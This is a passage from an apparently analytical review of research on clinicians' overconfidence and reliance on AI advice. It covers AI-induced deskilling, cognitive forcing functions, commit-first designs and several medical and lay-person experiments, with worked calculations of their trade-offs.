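The way an AI explains its answers may also matter. Koch cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations can help people judge their own limits and choose what to delegate. In Koch's view, explanations help when they let people compare their own reasoning with the model's. For example, a GP who reads that the software relied on an irregular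 border can ask herself whether she looked at the border, which three fluent paragraphs about melanoma would not prompt her to do.

### A cautious AI and its pupils

A cautious AI might reduce people's overconfidence if they adopt its level of confidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the preprint on judging white blood cells, tested this on 300 novices recruited online. They studied 40 example cells before three phases of judgements. In the first, they stated the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast, and saw the true answer after each one. In the second, they judged another 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each judgement. In the third, they judged cells without feedback or AI, and their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score.

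Three groups saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time, but in different forms. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which tended to understate its accuracy because it had learned from averaged human judgements. For another group, the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match the model's real accuracy, which pushed more than 80% of them to either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The last group saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

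| What people saw | Calibration error of the display | People's error before the AI | People's error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Adjusted, confident probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | Essentially unchanged |
| Labels only | None shown | 0.067 | Essentially unchanged |

Only the display that misrepresented the model's accuracy made people better calibrated. Before they saw it, when they stated a probability of 90%, the real probability was roughly 65%. Afterwards, it was about 77%, so they were still overconfident, but much less so.

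The confident display didn't make calibration detectably worse, although the results from Li and colleagues suggested it might. Almost half of the novices' answers were already at the extremes, so they may have had little room to become surer. The novices were also still badly overconfident even though they had just seen the true answers for 100 cells, which fits the disappointing result with GP trainees.

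People who saw the cautious display didn't learn which cells were hard. All three groups classified cells 3 or 4 percentage points more accurately by the end, with no clear difference between them. The resolution of the cautious group's judgements rose from about 0.06 to 0.07, but this gain wasn't reliably larger than the other groups'.

The researchers also looked for learning that these measures might miss. They corrected everyone's probabilities statistically for general overconfidence, both before and after the work with the AI. If people had only become more cautious across the board, this correction would cancel the change. If they had learned to be sure about easy cells and unsure about hard ones, some improvement would remain. Very little did, and no more among people who had seen probabilities than among those who had seen only labels. (This was an exploratory comparison of graphs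 rather than a formal test.)

### Why caution alone doesn't find the mistakes

A general drop in confidence can correct calibration without changing which cases a doctor doubts. Suppose a GP sees 100 patients and feels surer about half of them than about the other half:

| | 50 surer cases | 50 less sure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 80% | 60% |
| Confidence at first | 95% | 75% |
| Confidence after a general drop of 15 points | 80% | 60% |

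She starts out overconfident by 15 points and ends up perfectly calibrated. But if a colleague agrees to review the 50 cases she is least sure about, she will choose the same 50 before and after the change. Those cases include 20 of her 30 mistakes. The other ten are among the cases she feels surer about, and she is no better at identifying them than before.

The drop in confidence does help her decide how many patients to hand over. Suppose she knows that her software is right 70% of the time in both groups. At first, she trusts herself over the software in every case and gets 70 right. Once her confidence has fallen, she hands over the 50 cases she is less sure about, and the total rises to 75. So caution can help a doctor decide when to rely on a tool, provided she could already rank her cases to some extent.

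A general correction also suits only the kind of work on which people learned it. The novices judged equal numbers of blasts and other cells, and got about 70% right. A doctor who became more cautious after a run of hard cases might then be needlessly unsure about her usual patients, as the GP trainees apparently were about the cases they got right.

Software that understates its probability of being right could also lead clinicians to reject good advice. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time on images like the one in front of the GP but displays 70%. If she is 80% sure of a different answer, she will overrule the software when she should have followed it. The researchers recommend keeping the accurate probability available and clearly labelling any figure altered for teaching. They also note that nobody knows how long the improvement lasts, because they tested people in the same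 session, or whether it would occur in trained clinicians.

### When skill changes

Even a doctor who had learned to judge her own skill accurately would need to keep updating that judgement, because AI might change her skill as well as her confidence. In *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues describe two ways AI could reduce doctors' skill. Experienced doctors may lose skills they no longer practise (deskilling), and trainees may never acquire those skills because the software answers questions they would otherwise have struggled with.

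The evidence for either is thin. The 22 publications in Natali and colleagues' systematic review were mostly interview studies, conceptual reviews and opinion pieces, which can show what doctors fear but not how much skill anyone has lost. The review also mentions that well-designed software could instead teach clinicians and keep their skills fresh.

Better evidence comes from schools. Koch describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practised with AI tutors based on GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the comparison group while they had it, but 17% worse when they had to work without it. A tutor designed to protect learning raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the later loss. A student who used the ordinary chatbot and judged her ability by her practice results would have become more confident while falling behind the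 comparison group.

The best-known measurement in clinicians comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out polyps. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If the patients were similar, the endoscopists were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the people in whom they would previously have found them.

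Critics point out that this was a before-and-after comparison and that the endoscopists' workload also rose after the AI arrived, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the drop. Three months also seems a short time for people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have started looking less carefully because they were used to software pointing things out. One study of 19 doctors isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

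Whatever the cause, an endoscopist who still judged herself by her earlier results would have overrated her unaided work. The study didn't measure whether the endoscopists noticed the change, which would have been hard because nobody tells an endoscopist about a polyp she didn't see. A GP who uses skin software with every patient would have a similar difficulty. Her results with the software might stay the same or improve while her unaided diagnoses got worse. To find out, she would have to diagnose some patients without it and learn which of them she got wrong.

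## Do forced pauses and required first answers reduce errors?

The surgeons Moulton interviewed slowed down because something prompted them to. A cognitive forcing function is meant to make doctors slow down whether or not they feel any doubt. Doctors were trying versions of this on themselves long before anyone built it into software.

### Rules for doctors to apply themselves

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, set out the idea in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that faulty thinking underlies most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could prevent many of them by learning where their thinking tends to go wrong. He described universal, generic and specific strategies; the specific ones target known pitfalls. For example, doctors may stop looking after they find one broken bone on an X-ray, so they could train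 themselves always to search for a second. Croskerry hoped that teaching such strategies would "inoculate" doctors against error, but he proposed them without testing them in a trial.

The proposal draws on the theory that people reason in two ways: quickly and automatically, as when a GP sees a keratosis and names it at once, or slowly and deliberately, as when she considers the patch's border, colour and history one by one. Croskerry and Nimmo (2011) apply this theory to everyday medical practice and argue that doctors who understand it can improve their decisions. On this view, many errors occur because a doctor quickly reaches a plausible answer and doesn't check it deliberately. A forcing strategy is meant to prompt that check.

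Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, describe forcing functions of very different strengths. The strongest make an error impossible. For example, if a hospital removes concentrated potassium from its wards, nobody there can inject it by mistake. Weaker ones are "if this, then that" rules or gentle nudges. Cognitive forcing functions, in the early form they define, depend on the clinician consciously applying a rule. This seriously limits them as a remedy for poor self-monitoring, because a doctor who doesn't realise she is in a risky situation has no reason to apply the rule for it.

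Commit-first designs also have a precedent in ordinary practice. According to Croskerry and colleagues, some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, and doctors can ask patients not to say what another doctor thought was wrong. Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published test of these habits.

### Medical tests before AI

Teaching cognitive forcing strategies did not work well when researchers tried it. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) describes a test with medical students on emergency placements. The researchers taught them about two traps: ending the search after one finding, and favouring a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. The students then worked through computer cases containing those traps, and fell into them about as often as students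 who hadn't had the teaching. Croskerry and colleagues had already described the effects of such training in an earlier study as minor.

Telling doctors to take more care didn't help either. Norman and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, had about 200 residents diagnose cases on a computer. They told some to work as quickly as they could and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer, but both groups got about 45% of the cases right. This is evidence against the idea that haste alone causes diagnostic errors, at least when all the information is already on the screen. It is weaker evidence about a busy clinic, where a hurried doctor may never ask a question whose answer would have changed the diagnosis.

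Deliberate reflection, a method that Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues developed, gives a doctor specific steps to follow, whereas an instruction to be careful doesn't tell her what to do with the extra time. She writes down her first diagnosis, then the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but can't see. She then lists alternatives and goes through the same steps for each before deciding. A GP who had called the patch on her patient's calf a keratosis would have to write down that its edge was uneven, and then say what else could cause that.

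The results for reflection are better. Croskerry, Mamede and colleagues report that it improved diagnosis in difficult cases and counteracted availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind most easily. In the trial of availability bias, residents who had recently come across a disease tended to diagnose it again in patients who only resembled the earlier one. Reviewing those cases step by step corrected some of the mistakes.

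Lambe and colleagues (2016) compared these approaches in a systematic review of 28 studies, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*. Guided reflection helped most consistently, but the studies measured success in different ways, and most participants were students or junior doctors. It is also unclear how widely clinicians would use guided reflection outside an experiment, since a resident with 12 patients waiting is unlikely to fill in a grid of findings for each of them. Hartigan and colleagues, in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, describe cognitive errors as difficult to identify and just as difficult to prevent.

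### Forcing people to think about an AI's advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They wanted to know why explanations so often failed to stop people following wrong suggestions. They suspected that people decide whether to follow an AI from a general impression of how good it is, rather than studying each explanation and noticing the bad ones, as designers had assumed. From the medical literature, they concluded that measures applied at the moment of decision work better than teaching beforehand, so they built theirs into the software, where nobody has to remember to use them.

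The analysis covered 199 members of the American public recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another that contained little carbohydrate.

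Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate saving and the similarity in flavour. (In one version of this plain design, the software also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure.) The forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but made people do something before they saw them:

- In the "on demand" design, they had to click a button to see the advice.
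- In the "update" design, they answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- In the "wait" design, they looked at a message for 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image.

Each participant used two of the interfaces, with 12 scored questions on each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
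| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design, such as a button or a short delay, found the main source of carbohydrate more than three times as often as people with plain explanations. But people who never saw the AI's advice did much better still. Wrong advice with a plain explanation lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. Almost half of the answers in the forcing designs still gave the AI's wrong ingredient.

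The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show whether making people wait works better than making them answer first.

### What forcing cost when the AI was right

Over all the questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy. If it helped so much when the AI was wrong, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't give accuracy for those questions separately, but simple arithmetic provides an estimate. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so:

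accuracy overall = ¼ × accuracy when the AI was wrong + ¾ × accuracy when it was right

When the advice was good, accuracy works out to (56 − ¼ × 8) ÷ ¾ = 72% with plain explanations and (57 − ¼ × 27) ÷ ¾ = 67% with forcing, so forcing apparently lowered accuracy by about 5 points. In a set of 12 questions, forcing added a little over half a correct answer on the three where the AI was wrong and removed a little under half on the nine where it was right.

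The same calculation for getting both choices right also gives a drop of about 5 points, from 46% to 41%. But the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted, and a drop of this size could be due to chance.

A real loss is plausible because someone who never clicks the button doesn't see the good advice, and someone who has already answered may defend that answer. Forcing would then reduce overreliance partly by increasing underreliance.

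If so, whether forcing helps depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people behaved exactly as they did in this experiment, but the AI was wrong on only 10% of the questions. They would find the carbohydrate source about 66% of the time with plain explanations and 63% with forcing. By the same calculation, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. That threshold is only as reliable as the 5-point estimate behind it, but it suggests that a hospital with very accurate software could end up with fewer correct decisions if it used forcing for every decision.

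In medicine, some errors are more serious than others, so the number of correct decisions isn't all that matters. If forcing stopped a GP from wrongly dismissing a melanoma but led her to refer a few more people with harmless patches to a dermatologist, most patients would probably accept that trade-off. The errors in the meal task did not differ this much in seriousness.

### Who liked it, and who gained

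Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designs trade off preventing overreliance against being liked, but the average ratings show only a slight trade-off. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64). They did not find the task more difficult with forcing, and the small drops in trust and liking could easily be due to chance. Participants liked both kinds of AI help better than no help.

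The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that the people who liked and trusted the system most did worst when the AI was wrong. But this has several possible explanations. One is that people who noticed the AI's mistakes may have rated it lower because they had good reason to trust it less.

The researchers also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition, and split them into a high and a low half. When the AI was wrong, the results were as follows:

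| | High: plain | High: forcing | Low: plain | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues infer that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think hard, and so could widen the gap between them and everyone else. This worry is reasonable, but the data don't establish it. The bottom row supports it to some extent, but the top row hardly does, since the gains were 21 and 17 points. The researchers also tested each half separately and found a clear improvement in only one, which doesn't show that this half improved more than the other.

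People in the high half trusted and liked the forcing designs less, although they did better with them. In the low half, forcing made no detectable difference to either rating. A hospital that judged a design by the ratings of people in the high half might therefore drop one that was helping them.

### Making people work on the AI's reasoning

A pause gives people time to think but doesn't make them use it. Some later designs try to direct the thinking. In work on partial explanations (2025), the software leaves out part of its reasoning so that people have to work it out themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that partial explanations, and explanations that contrast the AI's choice with a plausible alternative, have reduced overreliance, in some cases without making people less accurate. That would improve on the meal experiment, where any drop in reliance on bad advice seems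 to have come with a drop in reliance on good advice.

Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment shows that much may depend on the question people have to answer. They gave 214 members of the public in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, an AI had produced a plan and a draft that followed it. In three of the tasks, the researchers had planted a mistake in the plan, such as a missing step.

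One group had to choose a step in the AI's plan and identify the assumptions behind it. A second had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether they had spotted the mistake.

People who looked for assumptions overlooked planted mistakes least often, and people who imagined a change to the plan overlooked them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the one that just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues say that looking for assumptions most effectively reduced overreliance, but this comparison doesn't show that it was better than no forcing. Doing both exercises didn't help more than looking for assumptions alone,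 though people rated the combination most helpful.

An adjusted analysis in the same paper, which accounts for differences between participants and tasks, ranks the groups in the opposite order, with the assumptions group the least accurate. In this analysis, people also judged the flawed drafts more accurately than the sound ones, whereas the simple percentages show the opposite. Both reversals would occur if the model estimated the chance of a wrong answer when the researchers meant it to estimate the chance of a right one. If so, the exercise on assumptions did beat having no exercise. But this is a guess, and the result isn't safe to rely on until somebody has checked it.

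### Trials with clinicians

Three recent studies of doctors have tested a required first answer or a prompt to reflect. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied whether the doctor or a language model answered first. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, had orthopaedists commit to a reading of an X-ray before any help appeared. Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues, in *Unseen but Influential*, added a pop-up window to software for GPs.

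| | Everett and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues | Hallaert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 American doctors | 16 orthopaedists | 10 GPs |
| Cases | Up to six written cases | 18 X-rays of the spine | Two written cases |
| What doctors had to do | Answer before seeing the AI's answer | Answer before seeing similar past cases | Say whether they agreed with the AI |
| Comparison | Seeing the AI's answer first | The same doctors' first answers | The same software without the pop-up |
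| Accuracy measured | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three studies used AI advice with planted errors to compare doctors who faced a forcing step with doctors who didn't, so they can't show whether forcing protects clinicians the way it partly protected the lay people judging meals. They do show how doctors behave when software makes them commit to an answer or reflect.

### Who should answer first?

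Everett and colleagues followed up the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a language model barely improved doctors' scores. They used the same cases and marking scheme, but wrote detailed instructions that made the model, a version of GPT-4, behave more like a colleague. It gave its own diagnoses, listed where they agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and commented on each possibility.

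Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Another 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers. The doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%.

Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw it first, and if anything did slightly worse. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The trial was large enough to detect a 10-point difference but not a 3-point one. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and proposed next steps, the part of the score that matters most to a patient. This was one of several comparisons, so it deserves some caution, but it runs against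 the expectation that seeing the AI's answer early does harm.

A likely reason is that the advice was good. The model alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the calculation, so a doctor who leaned towards its answer was usually leaning towards a good one. The meal experiment suggests that forcing has a downside when the AI is right, as it mostly was here. If the advice had contained planted errors, as in the Pakistani trial, doctors who answered first might well have outperformed the others. A hospital can therefore learn little from Everett and colleagues' result about what happens when the software is badly wrong.

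The 75% comes from the same doctors' first attempts, not from a separate group, so some of their 7-point rise could be due to a second look at the case. That seems unlikely to explain most of the rise. In this group, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after doctors saw the AI's analysis, so committing to an answer didn't stop them from changing it.

In the trial, the doctors' first answers also apparently influenced the model's, a problem that earlier work on forcing hadn't had to consider. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and the researchers had instructed the model to ignore them. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases and found that all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list, which was meant to be independent, in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first,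 compared with 3% where the AI did.

Suppose a GP enters "keratosis" and the software then also lists keratosis. She will take this as confirmation, although the software may only be repeating her answer. A required first answer is meant to keep the doctor's judgement independent of the AI's, but here it made the AI's judgement less independent of hers. The software could easily prevent this by recording her answer but withholding it from the model until the model has produced its own.

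Answering first took little extra time. Doctors spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions widened the difference to about a minute and a half.

### Similar cases instead of an answer

Cabitza and colleagues worried that any software that gives doctors an answer will make them dependent on it, so their software gave none. Sixteen orthopaedists (ten specialists and six residents) judged from spinal X-rays whether a vertebra was fractured. The software then showed them three similar X-rays from its files with the correct diagnoses. Two had the same diagnosis the doctor had just given, and one had the opposite. The doctor could then keep or change the answer.

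Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Doctors changed 16 of 288 decisions, correcting 11 mistakes and introducing five. If the similar cases had made no difference and changes were equally likely to correct or introduce a mistake, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. The researchers calculate that doctors would avoid one mistake for every 50 or so decisions, but the results can't support that figure because the effect may be zero.

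More strikingly, the doctors seldom changed their minds, and they kept 50 of their 61 wrong answers. Committing to an answer may have made them attached to it, as critics of commit-first designs would expect. But the software also showed each doctor two cases that matched their answer for every one that didn't, which could easily have reassured those who were wrong. Because every doctor answered first, the study can't separate these explanations. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study revised their answers much more readily, perhaps because the AI's output stated outright that its answer differed from theirs.

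Six of the ten specialists became more accurate after seeing the similar cases, but none of the six residents did. Even so, the residents rated the help as more useful than the specialists did. The residents had started out more accurate (83% against 76%), so they had somewhat less to gain. Still, their ratings are another reason not to judge such tools by asking doctors whether they help.

### A pop-up that nobody noticed

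Hallaert and colleagues tested a milder kind of friction. Ten GPs each worked through two invented consultations using a mock-up of medical-records software. They entered their notes and clicked a button to receive a diagnosis, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4. A window first reminded the GP of her responsibility and asked whether she agreed with the diagnosis in one of the two consultations. She could edit the diagnosis in both.

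Seven of the GPs changed the suggested diagnosis when they had the pop-up. Three changed it without the pop-up, and all three were among the seven, so the evidence for an effect rests on the four who changed it only with the pop-up. Hallaert and colleagues report a p-value just under 0.05, but they used an approximation that isn't reliable for such small numbers. If the pop-up had no effect, all four would still have made their change in the same version one time in eight, so the evidence is weak. In interviews afterwards, none of the GPs said they had noticed a difference between the two versions.

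Even if the pop-up did make doctors edit the AI's suggestions more often, their diagnoses may not have improved. The study didn't report whether the edits made the diagnoses more accurate, and a GP had checked beforehand that the suggestions were relevant and realistic. If most of them were right, more editing could have introduced mistakes. Counting edits, like counting how often doctors accept advice, doesn't show whether they did so in the right cases.

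The interviews also suggest that prompts to reflect have limits. Three GPs said they had hesitated to alter the suggestion even though they only partly agreed with it, and left it unchanged in both versions. Some accepted a diagnosis they disagreed with. These doctors had already done the thinking the pop-up was meant to prompt, and still accepted the software's answer.

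## What do such measures do when clinicians misjudge their limits?

Friction gives a doctor a reason to stop, but it usually leaves her to decide what to do next. Each design therefore still depends to some extent on how well she judges her own limits, and if she judges them poorly, she can misuse each one in a different way.

### What each design asks of the doctor

A doctor who has to click for advice must first notice that she needs it, but when the faculty in Friedman's study made mistakes, they didn't suspect they were wrong about a quarter of the time.

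A tool for rethinking doubtful diagnoses had the same limitation in an American hospital. In *Diagnostic Reboot*, Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021) told senior residents to use it whenever a patient's diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission, so even an excellent tool could not have helped a patient whose wrong diagnosis nobody doubted. The residents identified 32 patients with uncertain diagnoses in six months, only seven of them while the tool was in use. These numbers are far too small to show whether it worked.

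A commit-first design works only if the clinician's first answer is worth comparing with the software's. If the GP has seen a condition only twice, her answer may be little better than a guess, and a disagreement with the software mostly shows that she doesn't know. She may also feel she has to defend "keratosis" once she has typed it. That may be one reason Cabitza's orthopaedists changed so few of their wrong answers.

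A pause helps only if the doctor already knows the relevant facts. For example, a GP who has learned that some melanomas look very much like keratoses may remember it during a 30-second pause.

Some software makes doctors type a reason before they can override a recommendation. This makes it harder to reject advice but not to accept it, and it relies on the doctor to know whether her objection is sound. A GP who learned the wrong criteria for melanoma can type "regular border, no concern" in good faith. Another may be right to disagree but accept the recommendation because she can't explain why.

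### Which cases does friction change?

The invented GP described earlier diagnoses 90% of her 60 familiar patients correctly and 40% of her 40 unfamiliar ones, while her software is right 80% of the time with both groups. In this example, she has been following the software for everyone, so 80 of her diagnoses are correct. A forcing step then makes her go back to her own answer for ten patients.

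| The ten patients | Gained on familiar cases | Lost on unfamiliar cases | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly (6 familiar, 4 unfamiliar) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 79 |
| 8 familiar, 2 unfamiliar | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| All familiar | 1.0 | 0 | 81 |
| All unfamiliar | 0 | 4.0 | 76 |

On average, she gains 0.1 correct diagnoses for each familiar patient and loses 0.4 for each unfamiliar one, so she needs more than four familiar patients for every unfamiliar one to make a net gain. Going back to her own answer at random won't produce that ratio, because only 60% of her patients are familiar cases.

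The general rule is:

change in correct diagnoses = number of cases she takes back × (her accuracy on those cases − the software's accuracy on them)

Friction helps overall only if the doctor is more accurate than the software on the cases where friction changes her answer. Her average accuracy doesn't show whether she is. If the software were right 95% of the time with all patients, she would be less accurate than it even on familiar cases, and would need a specific reason to trust her own judgment about a particular patient.

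An even spread may also understate her losses. Friction can change her answer only when she and the software disagree, and they disagree more often about unfamiliar patients. If they make mistakes independently, one will be right and the other wrong about roughly 16 familiar patients and 22 unfamiliar ones. She will be right about 11 or so of the 16 and three of the 22. If she stands by her own answer in ten of these 38 disagreements, chosen at random, she loses 2.6 correct diagnoses rather than one.

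An override box reverses the gains and losses. Suppose the GP has been trusting her own diagnoses, and the box leads her to accept the software's answer for ten patients. She gains one correct diagnosis if they are spread evenly, but loses one if all ten are familiar cases. The box can thus protect the patients of a doctor who misjudges her limits, provided the software is good, but it also discourages her from objecting in the cases she knows best.

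### What residents did with a second look

Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, tested whether doctors would use a second look on the right cases. The participants were 47 residents in Hamilton, Canada, who had no advice from software. They diagnosed 16 written cases, with about 20 minutes for the whole set. They were then told to reconsider every diagnosis carefully, and they chose which ones to change. Half of them could reread the full case, while the others saw only the patient's main complaint and photograph.

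The residents changed only 60 of their 745 diagnoses, and they mostly chose weak ones. On a scale where 2 meant correct, 1 partly correct and 0 wrong, the diagnoses they changed had originally averaged 0.64, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. So they had some sense of which answers were doubtful. The results were still disappointing:

| | Correct after the second look | Not fully correct after it |
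|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 306 | 3 |
| Not fully correct at first | 16 | 420 |

They corrected 16 diagnoses and spoiled three, which raised the average score from 1.20 to 1.22. The condition for a net benefit held, but in so few cases that it hardly mattered. The residents left about 130 of their 158 completely wrong diagnoses as they were. (The paper's discussion puts the share of incorrect diagnoses "revised correctly" at 18%, but according to its results that is the share of completely wrong diagnoses that residents changed at all.)

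Residents who noticed a weak diagnosis also couldn't necessarily improve it much. After revision, these diagnoses averaged 0.90, still well below the ones residents had kept. Residents who could reread the full case made more changes but were no more accurate.

The 60 changes probably understate how often the residents had doubts, because a resident who suspects her diagnosis is wrong but can't think of a better one will leave it alone. They also spent an average of 17 seconds on each case the second time, compared with 97 the first time, and they couldn't look anything up.

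### Missing knowledge or poor reasoning?

Monteiro and colleagues think the residents didn't know enough to correct their mistakes, and recommend improving doctors' knowledge and experience. Geoffrey Norman, who worked on the study, has long argued that gaps in knowledge cause more diagnostic errors than haste or bias. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and Wyer (2024) again treat knowledge as central and dispute the claim that fast, intuitive thinking is the only source of error.

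Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, argue instead that doctors often know about the right diagnosis but fail to consider it, and that teaching them about cognitive biases could help. Their evidence includes an analysis of more than 23,000 malpractice cases, 20% of which involved diagnostic errors. Of the cases with diagnostic errors, 73% included an identifiable lapse in reasoning, whereas only 3% of all the malpractice cases resulted from a lack of knowledge.

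Those two percentages have different denominators. Even if every case in the 3% involved a diagnostic error, missing knowledge would account for 15% of the diagnostic errors, far below 73%.

But malpractice files are poor evidence for telling the two causes apart. Readers already know that the patient was harmed, and can easily find a step the doctor should have taken. "She never considered melanoma" could describe a doctor who forgot to think of it or one who didn't know that a melanoma could look the way this one did.

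Royce and colleagues make a better case against Norman's 2014 trial. The residents told to be careful spent only about 20 seconds longer on each case, and nobody taught them how to reflect. One of the cases was a textbook example of carbon monoxide poisoning, which senior residents would probably recognise halfway through, so more thought could hardly have changed their answer.

Royce and colleagues concede that training doctors to resist bias is unlikely to help in the short term if they lack the relevant knowledge. They describe a study in which residents were told to reflect before answering test questions. This helped stronger residents on questions of any difficulty, but helped weaker residents only on the easier ones.

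Other research shows a similar pattern. Hartigan and colleagues describe a study in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to correct a wrong one.

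The two sides disagree about how many errors come from missing knowledge, but they largely agree about when reflection works. A pause should mainly help a doctor who knows about a disease but hasn't thought of it. Yet the software can help that doctor just by naming the disease, because she can then check the patient for it. A doctor who has never learned about the disease gets nothing from a pause and can't check the software's advice. If the software is usually right, her patient may be better off if she follows the advice.

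### Does forcing work only for experts?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, write that forcing functions may require users to have some expertise in the task to reduce automation bias. They cite *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough* (Banovic, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which concerns how untrustworthy AI can gain people's trust. Banovic worked on both papers. The remark does not specify how much expertise is enough, but it fits the findings about reflection.

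Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on judging violence risk in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study led from Columbia University, tested lay people and doctors and varied who answered first. The 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In a separate and much harder task, 153 primary care physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions.

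Everyone judged 12 photographs twice. The researchers randomly assigned some people to answer alone and then again with the AI's suggestion. The others answered with the suggestion first, then reconsidered their answers with the suggestion hidden.

| | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Correct with AI | 75.8% | about 33% |
| AI's own accuracy | 83.3% | about 79% |

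(For doctors, "correct" means that their first-choice diagnosis was right.)

When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on how the AI explained its answer, while the doctors' accuracy barely changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the doctors from bad advice.

But the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first choice of diagnosis was right only about one time in nine, so many could have switched from one wrong diagnosis to another without affecting their accuracy. Better support for the researchers' conclusion comes from 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the doctors did on the same task.

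Even that comparison depends on an awkward measure. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Suppose a doctor ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time. If the AI was wrong about two of her photographs, there is a 78% chance that she would be wrong about both too, so she could be classed as deferential despite ignoring the AI.

The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. That may well be true, but people who are poor at a task will tend to meet the definition of deferential whether or not the AI influences them.

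### What the order of answers changed

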